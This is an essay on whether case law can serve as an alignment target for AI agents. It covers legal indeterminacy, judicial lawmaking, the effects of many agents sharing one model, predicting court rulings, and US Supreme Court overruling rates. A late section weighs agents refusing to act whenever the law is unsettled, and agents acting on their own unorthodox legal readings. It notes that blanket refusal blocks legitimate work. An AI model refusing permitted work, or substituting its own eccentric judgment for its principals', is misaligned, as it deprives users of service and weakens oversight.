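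A deeper objection comes from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, and Pi's theorems appear to be of the same kind. The wording of a rule cannot determine how to apply it. If a traffic code requires motor vehicles to stop at red lights, it is logically possible to read "motor vehicles" as excluding a blue Mercedes on Tuesdays. Any number of past cases would fit that reading, provided that none involved a blue Mercedes on a Tuesday. Solum accepts the logic but denies that it matters in practice. Drivers, police officers and judges share a way of applying the rule and correct anyone who departs from it.

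This works for people because they already belong to the community that corrects them. A trained system has to learn the shared practice from its training data, which are compatible with readings that no lawyer would consider. Neither the philosophical argument nor Solum's reply settles whether a system will learn how lawyers apply precedents, so that has to be tested by experiment.

Singer accepted that observers can predict many decisions but attributed this to the judge's role, the customs of the community and the judge's ideology rather than to legal rules. Solum replies that the simplest explanation is that judges read the rules and try to follow them, as they often report doing, and that Singer describes no mechanism by which the other factors produce results independently of the rules. Solum's argument seems stronger. But even if Singer were right, a developer could still use the regularities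 in judges' decisions, as long as judges continued to share the same outlook.

Ken Kress objected in 1989 that the argument from contradictory values confuses the motives behind a law with the law itself. Legislators may be torn between drivers' freedom and pedestrians' safety and still enact a speed limit of thirty miles an hour. Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, argued that values can compete without contradicting each other.

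Leiter accepts that easy cases refute the strong thesis, but complains that examples about antitrust law and opening paragraphs prove little because nobody would ever bring such cases. Defenders who choose them make the law look better, just as critics may make it look worse by studying only hard cases. He also thinks that Solum overstates the importance of underdeterminacy. If the law lets a judge rule for either side, the judge's choice between them is still unconstrained, which will trouble anyone worried about the legitimacy of courts.

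The first complaint applies directly to AI. An agent that books a restaurant table commits no antitrust offence, but a million such bookings would not show that law can constrain agents. Cases are informative when the user could gain by breaking the law and the law still gives one answer. For example, if the shop owner tells the agent to sell the customer's laptop and keep the money, no competent lawyer could defend the instruction. The settled core of law therefore includes cases that are not trivial.

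The second complaint has less force here because the advocates of legal alignment want law to set only a lower bound on conduct. Leiter is right that knowing no court would order a marriage doesn't help the agent decide whether to book the courier, since the law leaves both options open. But if law is only underdeterminate, it still bars acts outside the permitted set and leaves the choice within it to something else, such as the user's instructions, the developer's specification or whatever values the system has acquired in training.

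### Why easy cases go unnoticed

Clear law rarely produces lawsuits. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer helped to explain how this selection effect made the strong thesis look plausible to people who spent their lives reading cases. He credited the modern development of the idea to George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued in 1984 that litigated disputes are an unrepresentative sample. Solum notes that people don't even recognize easy cases as cases because the law is clear, which would distort any attempt to count them.

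However, people also go to court for reasons other than unclear law. Leiter points out that Priest and Klein's theory concerns outcomes that the parties cannot predict. An outcome can be unpredictable even when the rule is clear, for example because the jury may be prejudiced. A litigated case is therefore not necessarily legally open.

The legal realists, including Llewellyn, mostly made a limited claim. Leiter (2009), writing on his philosophy blog, took most of them to hold only that the law is indeterminate in most of the cases that reach appeal. That view is compatible with the law being clear about nearly everything people do.

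The selection effect supports the settled-core reply, since an AI agent's requests come from ordinary life rather than from appealed cases. But not all of its users have ordinary aims. Once an agent reliably refuses clearly illegal orders, users who want more than it allows have a reason to design requests that fall just outside the clear cases. Some tax advisers already make a living designing transactions this way. The share of requests that fall within the core may therefore shrink as agents get better at following settled law.

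Critics have also tried to save most of the strong thesis by restricting it to important cases. According to Solum, this works only if "important" means something other than "unclear". The laws on murder and ordinary commercial contracts are important, yet much of the law on both is settled.

Robert Gordon, another member of the movement, retreated to the claim that present regularities are not necessary, because political change could replace them with others. Leiter replies that defenders of easy cases only ever claimed that such cases are easy now. That reply is enough if the question is whether today's judges follow the law, but it doesn't show that cases will be decided the same way next year, as a fixed alignment target would require.

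### Hart's core and penumbra

H. L. A. Hart set out a position between these extremes well before the critics wrote. His best-known example, from 1958, is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. As Coleman and Leiter summarize him, judges follow the law when a case falls within the core of a general term, but must use discretion when it falls within the penumbra around it.

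In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart attributed this open texture to two human limitations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the ones they miss. The people who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered a child's electric car. When one appears, somebody still has to choose between quiet and the child's enjoyment.

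The rule-makers could have tried to make the choice earlier by giving "vehicle" a rigid definition. Hart thought this would settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A developer would do the same by writing the bicycle holding into the agent's instructions as a rule that no repairer may hand over any goods without permission. The agent would gain a clear rule, but it would have to refuse a sensible repair because the customer's phone was switched off. Some of the openness that makes case law a poor fixed target exists because a more rigid rule would give bad answers.

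Precedent raises a further problem because it conveys a rule by example. Hart compares a father who tells his son that men must take off their hats in church with one who takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he moved, or whether he put the hat under the seat. He does this using common sense and his knowledge of what adults care about. Hart accepted that there is no single method of extracting the rule from a precedent, but he thought that the rule was in little doubt in the great majority of precedents, and that the head-note, the short summary that law reports print above a judgment, was "usually correct enough."

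H. L. A. Hart wrote that the person who denies that there are any rules is sometimes a "disappointed absolutist", who expects rules to settle everything, discovers that they don't, and concludes that they settle nothing. This description fits defenders of the strong indeterminacy thesis well. It also applies to anyone who rejects case law as an alignment target merely because it leaves some cases open, since every general standard written in ordinary language does the same. A critic has to show that the open cases are too numerous, too harmful or too hard to recognize.

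Whether a case belongs to the core of a rule depends on the rule's purpose as well as its words. Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher, illustrated this in a reply to Hart, whose example was a rule against vehicles in the park. Fuller asked what would happen if veterans wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial. An agent that only matched words would therefore count some cases as core that are not, and exclude others that are.

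The settled-core reply is in effect Hart's position applied to machines, and it holds on his view if the agent can judge purposes about as well as a lawyer. It gives the agent no guidance in the penumbra, where the rules don't settle the case. A judge's office requires a decision in such cases and gives that decision authority, but the agent holds no such office. Hart accepted that judges who use their discretion in these cases do something close to legislating.

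### Dworkin's right answers

Dworkin rejected Hart's account of hard cases. He argued that law includes rules, precedents, and the moral principles that best justify them. In his view, these principles still provide an answer when the rules give no clear one, so one party normally has a right to win before the judge decides.

Dworkin's main illustration in *Law's Empire* (1986) is *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the House of Lords decided in 1982. A road accident killed one of Mrs McLoughlin's children and injured her husband and other children. She was at home, heard the news about two hours later, and suffered severe shock after seeing her family in hospital. Earlier cases, including *Hambrook v Stokes*, had allowed claims for shock by people who were at an accident or reached the scene soon afterwards. None had clearly covered someone who first saw the victims in hospital.

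Dworkin imagines Hercules, a judge with unlimited skill and time, who tests the principles that might explain the earlier cases. A principle has to fit those cases reasonably well. If more than one does, Hercules chooses the one that shows the cases in the best moral light.

| Principle | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Nobody may recover for emotional injury alone | Does not fit, since earlier courts allowed such claims |
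| People may recover for shock only if they suffered it at the scene | Fits the shock cases, but draws a line that Dworkin thinks no principle of justice supports |
| People may recover for any injury that carelessness causes, however unlikely | Conflicts with the many decisions that limit liability to foreseeable harm |
| People may recover for any foreseeable injury | Fits |
| People may recover for foreseeable injury, unless liability would be ruinous and out of proportion to the fault | Fits |

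To choose between the last two, Hercules has to decide which is fairer. Dworkin thinks there is a correct answer, but that finding it takes moral judgment as well as reading precedents.

The Lords all found for Mrs McLoughlin but gave different reasons. Lord Bridge relied mainly on foreseeability, while Lord Wilberforce wanted to keep limits based on closeness in time and space. In a 1991 case about the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, the Lords adopted limits much like Wilberforce's. If Hercules would have chosen foreseeability alone, English courts have been getting the law wrong ever since. A developer who accepted Dworkin's theory would then have to choose whether to train an agent on the right answer or on the answer that courts will enforce.

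Coleman and Leiter think that Dworkin later relaxed his view that every case has a right answer. On their reading, his early work requires this view because one party must already hold the right, while *Law's Empire* no longer depends on it. They add that Dworkin hardly ever acknowledged the change, and that he still believed almost all cases have right answers.

If Dworkin is correct, an AI agent needs moral judgment to find out what the law is. That weakens one reason for choosing law over ethics as a target, which is that law is clearer. Law remains clearer when only one principle fits the cases, but when several fit, two systems with different moral outlooks could read the same precedents perfectly and find different law. Leiter distinguishes between whether an answer exists and whether anyone can justifiably claim to have found it. He argues that the more moral material a theory counts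 as law, the more contestable its answers become and the less useful they are for prediction.

Dworkin's theory leaves most of the settled core in place, since no plausible principle would allow the shop to steal the laptop. But he regarded easy cases as hard cases with obvious answers, and principles can sometimes change an answer that looked settled. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), a grandson murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit. An agent that had read only the statute would have counted his right to the money as part of the settled core. However, few people would find the result surprising, so a system with ordinary moral understanding might have predicted it.

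### Whether the law ever runs out

Most legal scholars now accept that the law sometimes fails to decide a case. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively denies this, at least for American law. His conclusion is close to Dworkin's, but he doesn't rely on the premise that moral principles necessarily help to determine what the law is. For Capps, the law decides a case only if it directs a judge to an outcome, meaning that a competent judge can reach that outcome by following the law. An instruction to guess a number that a machine has picked at random has one correct answer but gives no direction. An instruction to say how many pieces a chess player starts with directs people to sixteen, even though they have to consult the rules of chess.

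Capps opens with judges in New York and Virginia who faced discipline after deciding questions by tossing a coin. He asks what was legally wrong with the coin toss if the law gave no answer to those questions. Any duty to decide in a better way, he argues, would itself be part of the law and would point to an outcome. He adds that judges almost never admit in their opinions that the law gave no answer, so those who think this happens often have to call judges insincere or confused.

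The coin-tossing argument is weaker than it looks. Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher, suggested that judges must never give up looking for an answer, because otherwise they would be tempted to stop too early. Capps replies that a judge who realizes there is no answer cannot keep looking for one. But he also says judges find it very hard to tell an exact tie from a case that slightly favors one side. If judges can rarely be sure that a case is a tie, a ban on coin-tossing makes sense even if ties exist.

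Capps's account of how the law fills its gaps is more persuasive. Legal officials have a duty to use any discretion for the common good, so a rule that a judge "may" do something does not let the judge act on a whim. Where doubt remains, the burden of persuasion decides the case. Suppose a town bans yellow houses and prosecutes the owner of one on the border between yellow and orange. If it is not true that the house is yellow, the town has failed to prove its case and the owner wins. If the law does not assign the burden, it falls by default on whoever is asking the court to act. Capps concedes that the result depends on which theory of vagueness is right. Some philosophers hold that a borderline house is both yellow and not yellow, and on that theory the town would win.

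Capps also doubts that there are many gaps to fill. A polling station that opens from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. clearly gives people a fair chance to vote, and one that closes at 6.01 a.m. clearly does not. He thinks one extra minute somewhere in between would tip the balance, although nobody can know which. This sounds odd, but a philosopher who says the middle cases have no answer has to explain two sharp boundaries, one where those cases begin and one where they end. Judges in such cases make their best estimate, much as a cook estimates by eye where to cut two tablespoons from a stick of butter. On this view, when two careful judges disagree, at most one of them is right.

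For common-law cases, Capps's view is closer to Dworkin's than their different starting points suggest. Capps describes a common-law judge as looking for the result that best serves the common good within the limits set by precedent. An agent that reasoned the same way would also have to weigh values. The duty to serve the common good belongs to legal officials. It might extend to agents that do the work of government, where O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following is strongest, but it does not obviously bind the repair shop's agent.

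A customer or prosecutor must persuade a court that an act was illegal, but in Capps's theory this burden of persuasion only breaks ties, and most doubtful cases are not ties. A judge who thought about the laptop for long enough would probably decide for one side, possibly the customer's. If the agent relied on the burden to treat every doubtful act as permitted, it would in effect be following a clear-violation standard, under which an AI agent must refuse an act only when its illegality is clear. It would then sometimes do things that courts later held unlawful, and on Capps's view those acts would have been unlawful when the agent did them.

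## Whether applying unsettled law amounts to making law

If the laptop case reaches a judge, she will have to choose between two defensible results. Lawyers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether a judge who does this finds the answer in existing law or makes new law. The shop's agent faces the same choice earlier, when it decides whether to book the courier, but it holds no judicial office. If acting on an unclear point of law amounts to making law, agents that follow case law will be making law without the authority to do so.

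### From living oracles to legislators in the gaps

According to the declaratory theory, judges never make law. The Oxford professor William Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), called them "the living oracles" of the law. In his account, the common law is the established custom of the realm, and past judgments are the best evidence of that custom. A judge who rejects an absurd or unjust precedent is correcting a mistake about the custom, so he declares that the precedent "was not law", rather than that it was bad law. The theory that the law itself never changed helps to explain why an overruling normally applies to past conduct as well.

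But Blackstone also wrote that a decision turns what was "uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" into a permanent rule. If the point really was indifferent, custom had not settled it, so the judge did more than report a custom.

Jeremy Bentham, who had heard Blackstone lecture, attacked the theory for decades. According to *Towards a Linguistic Criticism of Legal Hegemony* (2019), he dismissed the natural law and the social contract behind Blackstone's doctrine as fictions, along with several devices that common lawyers used in everyday argument. He also wrote that judges make law the way people make it for their dogs, by waiting until the dog does something unwanted and then beating it. A shop owner who sent the laptop out in good faith and then lost in court would be in the dog's position.

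Bentham's follower John Austin mocked the "childish fiction" that the common law was "a miraculous something made by nobody". Unlike Bentham, he did not object to judges making law, and he thought society could not have managed without it.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that judges make law, but stressed that each can make only a little. Dissenting in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Jensen* (1917), he wrote that judges "do and must legislate, but they can do so only interstitially", that is, in the gaps between existing rules. No common-law judge could declare the doctrine of consideration, under which a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return, to be historical nonsense and refuse to enforce it. Likewise, the laptop judge could add an exception for handovers that are part of a repair, but could not abolish repairers' liability. In *Authority in the Common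 Law*, Jaffey describes a similar view as widely held today, that courts apply the rules of earlier cases and devise a new rule when they reach a gap. Jaffey finds some truth in this view but calls it problematic.

Hart's account of discretion belongs to this tradition. Dworkin used Bentham's complaint against it, arguing that a judge who creates a new duty punishes the loser for breaching a duty that did not exist at the time. Hart replied, in a postscript published after his death, that the loser in a hard case had no clear law to rely on.

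The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* traces the disagreement to what counts as part of the law. Dworkin, unlike Hart, includes everything a judge may properly rely on.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher in Hart's tradition, thought that judges often apply and make law in a single act. An interpretation has to be faithful to an original, but it also brings out something new. That would explain why judgments rarely contain a point where the judge stops applying the law and starts making it. According to the encyclopedia, this may also undermine Raz's own position, because it is harder to maintain that applying and making law are different if nobody can separate them in practice.

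In *Adjudication and the Law*, Endicott separates applying law from making it by asking which of the court's reasons the legal system had already committed courts to act on. In the laptop case, courts were already committed to the bicycle holding, but not to the idea that a handover is harmless when it is part of the repair. By this test, a judge who relies on that idea makes new law, even if her judgment reads like ordinary interpretation. Endicott adds that judges don't need to draw this distinction, and that imposing a new liability on past conduct can be just. A judge can ignore the distinction because she has authority both to apply the law and to develop it, whereas an AI agent has no authority to develop it.

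### What carries over to an AI agent

A judge in an unsettled case chooses among outcomes that the law leaves open, and her choice binds other people. If she and her colleagues keep making the same choice, people also begin to plan around it. People use "making law" to mean choosing an outcome, binding others or creating an expectation that others rely on, but these apply to an AI agent to different degrees.

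When the agent books the courier, it chooses one reading of the bicycle case and acts on it. A shop owner who books the courier himself makes the same choice, and a driver makes a similar one when he decides what speed is reasonable in fog, but nobody calls them lawmakers. Better data will not remove the choice. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) criticize judges who hope that a language model will reveal the ordinary meaning of a legal text. They argue that using a model this way still requires discretionary decisions, and that applying legal terms always involves values. An agent that reads the law for itself has to make similar decisions.

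The agent's choice does not bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a court's statement can become law because the court made it, but a repair shop's agent has no such power. If the laptop goes missing and the dispute reaches court, the judge does not have to defer to the agent's reading of the law.

A single agent acting for a private user is in much the same position as an ordinary citizen, so it seems wrong to say that it legislates. An agent that does an official's work is a harder case. If it interprets an unclear rule against someone applying for a benefit, that person goes without the money until somebody overturns the decision.

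### One answer, a million times

Private agents may still shape practice, because many of them can run on the same model. Suppose repair shops' agents face the same question of contract law a million times a year: did a customer who left a laptop for repair agree that the shop could send it to a specialist? Shop owners deciding for themselves would differ, and some would call the customer first, but the agents all answer yes.

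No court has to accept any of the million answers, but a court may read a trade's usual practice into a contract if the practice is regular and well known enough. After a few years, a shop that had lost a laptop could argue that every repairer sends laptops out and customers know this, so this customer agreed to it. If the court accepted the argument, the shop would have had permission, the bicycle holding would not apply, and the agents' answer would have become correct partly because they had kept giving it.

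In negligence law, a trade's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable after barges sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. A court could likewise hold that a million AI agents had all been careless.

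Scale can also speed up correction. If one laptop in a thousand goes missing and one in a hundred of the affected owners sues, a million handovers produce ten lawsuits. A court would probably rule soon, and the developer could then correct every agent with one update, much faster than a million shop owners would learn of the ruling.

If the agents always ask the customer first, no laptop leaves without permission, so nobody sues on that ground and no court decides the question. The whole trade would follow the cautious answer without it ever becoming law. The effect of scale on the law therefore depends on whether the agents' shared answer harms someone who has a reason to sue. Insurers and trade associations already make businesses behave alike by issuing standard forms, but those forms cover only the questions that somebody thought to include. A shared model would give similar answers even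 to questions that nobody had foreseen.

### When the governed shape the law

Kolt and colleagues raise a related worry about AI systems that help produce law by drafting statutes, interpreting legal texts or writing judgments. If these systems shape the law that governs AI, then the subjects of the law "in effect, write their own law" without any legitimate authority to do so. Kolt and colleagues warn that this could weaken human control over AI and distort the rule of law. They also worry that the law could lose legitimacy if its rules no longer come from human participation, or if AI systems cannot meet its demands for transparency and public explanation.

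Kolt and colleagues compare this circular process to "legal endogeneity", in which the people the law is supposed to control end up controlling it. They take the idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination. Employers set up grievance procedures and written policies, and judges came to treat these as evidence that an employer had complied. The employers influenced the law by adopting similar practices, even though they held no public office and their policies did not bind any court. The repair shops' agents would influence the law in the same way.

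As a remedy, Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AI systems in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions in human hands. Similarly, John Nay, who has proposed that AI systems learn human values from law, would let AI interpret law but let only humans set new precedent, which he takes to include legislation and regulation as well as judgments. These restrictions would keep AI systems from serving as legislators or judges, but they would not stop the shops' agents from creating a trade custom, because each agent would only be handling its own shop's orders.

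Even if AI systems are not allowed to decide cases, their answers may still influence judgments. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a dispute over whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word meant, though their answers did not decide the case. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman suspect that judges will turn to language models most often in hard cases, where the models may be least reliable, and warn that seeing even one answer can anchor a person's thinking. A judge who asked a chatbot whether customers expect shops to send laptops out might be consulting the same model that runs the shops. The prediction that judges will use models most in hard cases is a hypothesis, and two opinions by Newsom alone are weak evidence for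 it.

In *Cyborg Justice*, Crootof (2019) describes a further danger that she calls technological-legal lock-in. She is writing about courts that use AI to help decide cases, rather than AI agents that obey the law. The common law changes as judges build on earlier decisions in small steps, and as younger judges replace those who retire. A system trained on past decisions stays the same until someone retrains it, and the public may not notice the rules it applies. It also repeats its mistakes in every case it handles, whereas one judge's mistakes affect fewer people.

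Crootof doubts that letting human judges override the AI system would solve the problem. The system's designers would expect judges to step in only in exceptional cases, but when social attitudes change, its ordinary results become unfair. Judges may also come to trust the system too much, lose the skill to question it, or see its limits as a natural part of judging.

Outdated training data is less of a problem than it was in 2019 because agents can now look up current cases. But lock-in could still occur if courts had fewer disputes to decide. The law on dangerous products reached *MacPherson* because people injured by scaffolds, urns and cars kept suing makers who held a different view of their duties. If every maker had used the same cautious agent, there might have been fewer injuries, and Cardozo might have had no case in which to restate the rule.

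### How an agent could decide when the law is unclear

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. One is to rely on its own considered judgment, reasoning about the law much as a judge would. They concede that the agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that an agent willing to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also conclude that the law gives no answer. Observers would need a way to tell whether it was reading the law in good faith or inventing an excuse. This option leaves the choice entirely to the agent, and a million agents running the same model may share its eccentric readings. An eccentric trial judge, by contrast, decides only the cases in front of her, and a higher court can reverse her decisions.

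O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide and act accordingly. The idea goes back to Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" of what a court will do to someone who breaks it. As an account of what law is, this has a well-known weakness, because a judge on the highest court who asks what the law requires is not trying to forecast her own vote. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that prediction can still be a sensible way to act under uncertainty. It also leaves the courts to decide what the law means.

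The prediction needs limits, however. An agent might foresee a favourable outcome because it could bribe a juror, hide evidence, lie under oath or persuade the president to grant a pardon, but none of these would make the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a limit from the "Erie guess", named after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). When citizens of different American states sue each other in federal court, the judge often has to apply state law. If the state's courts have not settled the point, she guesses how the state's highest court would rule. She may not base her guess on the fact that the justice with the deciding vote takes bribes, and the agent's predictions would be limited in the same way.

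The comparison holds in that an Erie guess does not bind the state's courts, which can reject it in a later case, so the judge can decide the dispute without settling state law. But many states let a federal judge who is unsure send the question to their highest court, whereas an agent generally cannot ask a court to rule before there is a dispute. The limit also excludes only improper influence, and the repair shops' agents would influence a future ruling lawfully, by creating a custom. A developer could tell them to predict how a court would rule if it ignored the conduct of AI agents, but a real court might not ignore it, and the prediction would become less accurate as the custom grew.

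Prediction also exaggerates narrow majorities. Suppose that 55 judges in 100 would allow the handover. A hundred lawyers advising a hundred shops would probably give mixed advice, but a million agents that follow the more likely ruling would all allow the handover. The agents could instead choose at random in proportion to the odds, but then customers in the same position would get different treatment for no reason. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems with random outputs can make important decisions more arbitrary.

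O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the US executive branch are unlikely to come before a judge, so an AI agent would struggle to predict a ruling on them. The agent could instead follow the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose interpretations usually bind the executive branch, but then the government would be defining the limits on its own agents. This is a serious weakness in a proposal aimed above all at government AI agents.

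The LPE Project's *Critiquing Legal Futurism and Imagining a Radical Emancipatory Legal Liberalism* objects more generally that predictive approaches treat the legal system as a finished data set, when the system's legitimacy depends on people being able to examine and contest its decisions. This objection is weaker when the person affected can still sue after the agent has made its forecast, as the laptop's owner can, and stronger when the sum at stake is too small to justify a lawsuit or no court will hear the claim.

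O'Keefe and colleagues also expect future agents to be able to consult human lawyers in hard cases. A lawyer has professional duties and a licence to lose, but has no more power than the agent to settle the law, so consulting one only moves the choice to another person. If the developer's legal department writes one answer for every shop, practice becomes as uniform as before. If each shop's agent asks the shop's own lawyer, the answers will vary, but the fee may be higher than the price of the repair. A lawyer who routinely approves the agent's drafts may also come to trust them too much, as Crootof fears judges will.

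Finally, the agent could decline to act whenever it is in doubt. This would impose the strict reading of the bicycle case on the shop and leave the laptop broken, so it is not a neutral choice. Here the agent could do better by asking the customer, since permission takes the handover outside the bicycle holding on either reading. Many unsettled questions probably allow a similarly easy precaution, but others do not. If two former partners both claim the laptop, the shop may wrong the true owner either by keeping it or by giving it to the other partner.

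Widespread refusal would also leave courts with fewer chances to develop the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and Kolt and colleagues warn of new problems if AI systems never contest entrenched interpretations. As a compromise, the agent could tell the shop owner that the law is unsettled and let the owner decide. Different owners would then take different risks, and a customer who lost a laptop could sue and get a court to decide the question.

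## The record of overruling: how case law changes over time

If the dispute over the laptop reaches the state's highest court, that court can settle the question, but it can overrule its decision later. A developer who uses case law as an alignment target needs to know how often courts overrule their own decisions and how the law treats people who acted on the old rule. The best records are for the US Supreme Court.

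### When a top court overrules

The US Supreme Court has no fixed test for overruling precedent. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), it reconsidered *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognized a constitutional right to abortion. The Court asked whether *Roe*'s central rule had proved unworkable, whether people relied on it, whether later decisions had made it obsolete, and whether the facts behind it had changed. None of these gave it enough reason to overrule. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* quotes the conclusion of Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter that *Roe* "should be retained and once again reaffirmed". But the three justices discarded *Roe*'s division of pregnancy into trimesters, so the law changed even though the Court had reaffirmed the precedent.

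In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five of the nine justices overruled both *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. They considered the seriousness of the error, the quality of the reasoning, workability, the effect on other areas of law, and reliance. The three dissenters replied that only the Court's membership had changed since *Casey*, not the law or the facts. The majority pointed to *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had upheld racial segregation, and asked whether the Court had to wait through half a century of segregation before overruling it. Caputo contrasts the majority's statement that following precedent is a norm but "not an inexorable command" with the dissenters' charge that the majority had abandoned stare decisis.

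The two sides disagreed about whether a serious mistake is reason enough to overrule a precedent, or something else must have changed too. The majority's view makes it easier to correct injustice quickly. It also means a precedent lasts only as long as most current justices think it tolerable, so anyone forecasting the law must also forecast appointments.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled two more precedents on consecutive days in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress forbid presidents to fire commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that polices business practices, without cause. The next day, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* (2026), it overruled *Colorado II* (2001), which had upheld limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates.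 Dissenting in the second case, Justice Kagan wrote that the decision could join a "parade" of recent overrulings that resulted from "a new majority's new outlook" (JURIST, *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates*, 2026).

The table compares these cases with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron* (1984). Under *Chevron*, judges had accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

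| Decision | Precedent | What the Court considered | How it treated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Casey* (1992) | *Roe*, kept in part | Workability, reliance, later law, changed facts | People had planned their lives around *Roe* |
| *Dobbs* (2022) | *Roe* and *Casey*, overruled | Seriousness of the error, reasoning, workability, effect on other law, reliance | Only concrete reliance counts, as in property and contract |
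| *Loper Bright* (2024) | *Chevron*, overruled | Reasoning, workability, reliance | Agencies could change their readings, so the rule gave nobody much stability |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | *Humphrey's Executor*, overruled | Reasoning, consistency with other cases, workability, reliance | Congress had used the decision to gain power, which is not legitimate reliance |
| *National Republican Senatorial Committee* (2026) | *Colorado II*, overruled | Seriousness of the error, effects, reliance | Outside groups had relied on an unfair advantage |

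The Court lists different factors in different cases, even in decisions a day apart. The Congressional Research Service surveyed such decisions and concluded that overrulings are hard to predict, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of factors or explained how it weighs them. In all four overrulings, the Court found a reason to discount claims that people had relied on the precedent.

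Courts do sometimes keep a precedent because people have relied on it. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Court kept a much-criticized 1964 rule on patent royalties, partly because companies might have written contracts around it and Congress could change it. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important that a rule be settled "than that it be settled right". He made an exception for the Constitution, because legislatures can't easily correct the Court's mistakes there. Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* confirms that the Court often gives this reason for overruling constitutional decisions more readily than statutory ones. The repair shop's agent mostly deals with contracts and other people's property, where the case for keeping an old rule is stronger. Precedent is weakest on constitutional questions, which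 an agent working for the government faces more often.

The UK's highest court has no official list of factors for deciding when to overrule itself. When the House of Lords gave up its strict rule of following its own decisions in 1966, it said in a Practice Statement that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. The Lords said they would bear in mind the danger of upsetting past contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. Yet in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a criminal case, they overruled a decision they had made only a year earlier about attempts to commit impossible crimes. Lord Bridge, who had been in the earlier majority, wrote that when a serious error has distorted the law, "the sooner it is corrected the better". Courts therefore overrule themselves when the same judges change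 their minds, as well as when their members change.

### How often it happens

Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* uses the Library of Congress's list of overruled decisions. From the Court's founding to the end of its 2024 term, 236 of its 29,202 rulings overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, and Pew's figures on how long the overturned decisions had lasted include 292 decisions. The Court has therefore overturned about 1% of its decisions.

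The recent yearly rate of overruling is very low. In the 20 terms from 2005 to 2024, 21 rulings overturned older decisions. If each overturned as many as the historical average (292 ÷ 236, or about 1.24), together they overturned about 26, or 1.3 a year. About 28,900 decisions still stand, so any particular one had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being overturned in a given year. This estimate is rough, and its denominator includes thousands of old disputes that nobody cites any more. If only a tenth of the decisions still matter, the chance is higher but still small, at about 1 in 2,200.

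Of the 292 overturned decisions, 57% lasted fewer than 25 years, and 71 lasted a decade or less. Pew's percentages imply that about 2% of the Court's rulings on criminal procedure overturned an earlier decision, compared with about 0.8% of those on economic activity. Criminal procedure mostly governs police, prosecutors and courts, so changes to it matter most for AI agents that do officials' work.

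The rate has not obviously fallen since then. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, reports that the Court heard 59 cases in the term that began in October 2025. In at least two of them, *Slaughter* and the party spending case, the Court expressly overruled precedent.

A count of decisions also gives every overruling the same weight. *Divided Supreme Court Strikes Down Chevron in Landmark Decision* (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2024) describes *Loper Bright* as reversing four decades of precedent, but the case adds only one to the count. Lower courts had applied *Chevron* in thousands of cases, and after *Loper Bright* every judge had to read unclear regulatory statutes differently. The Court limited the disruption by saying its ruling did not reopen earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. Morrison's *John Roberts* (2026) instead measures change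 by subject and finds that the Court has overturned the law in at least ten major areas since 2005.

The Supreme Court also decides very little common law. State courts make most American contract and tort law and can overrule their own decisions, so the Supreme Court's record cannot show how long the laptop ruling would last.

### Changes that the lists leave out

The Library of Congress counts a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Court said so explicitly or used equivalent language. But Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) warns that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from the principles of related cases, and that opinions about any list of overruled decisions will differ. A line of cases can also transform a rule without any court overruling anything, as *MacPherson* showed.

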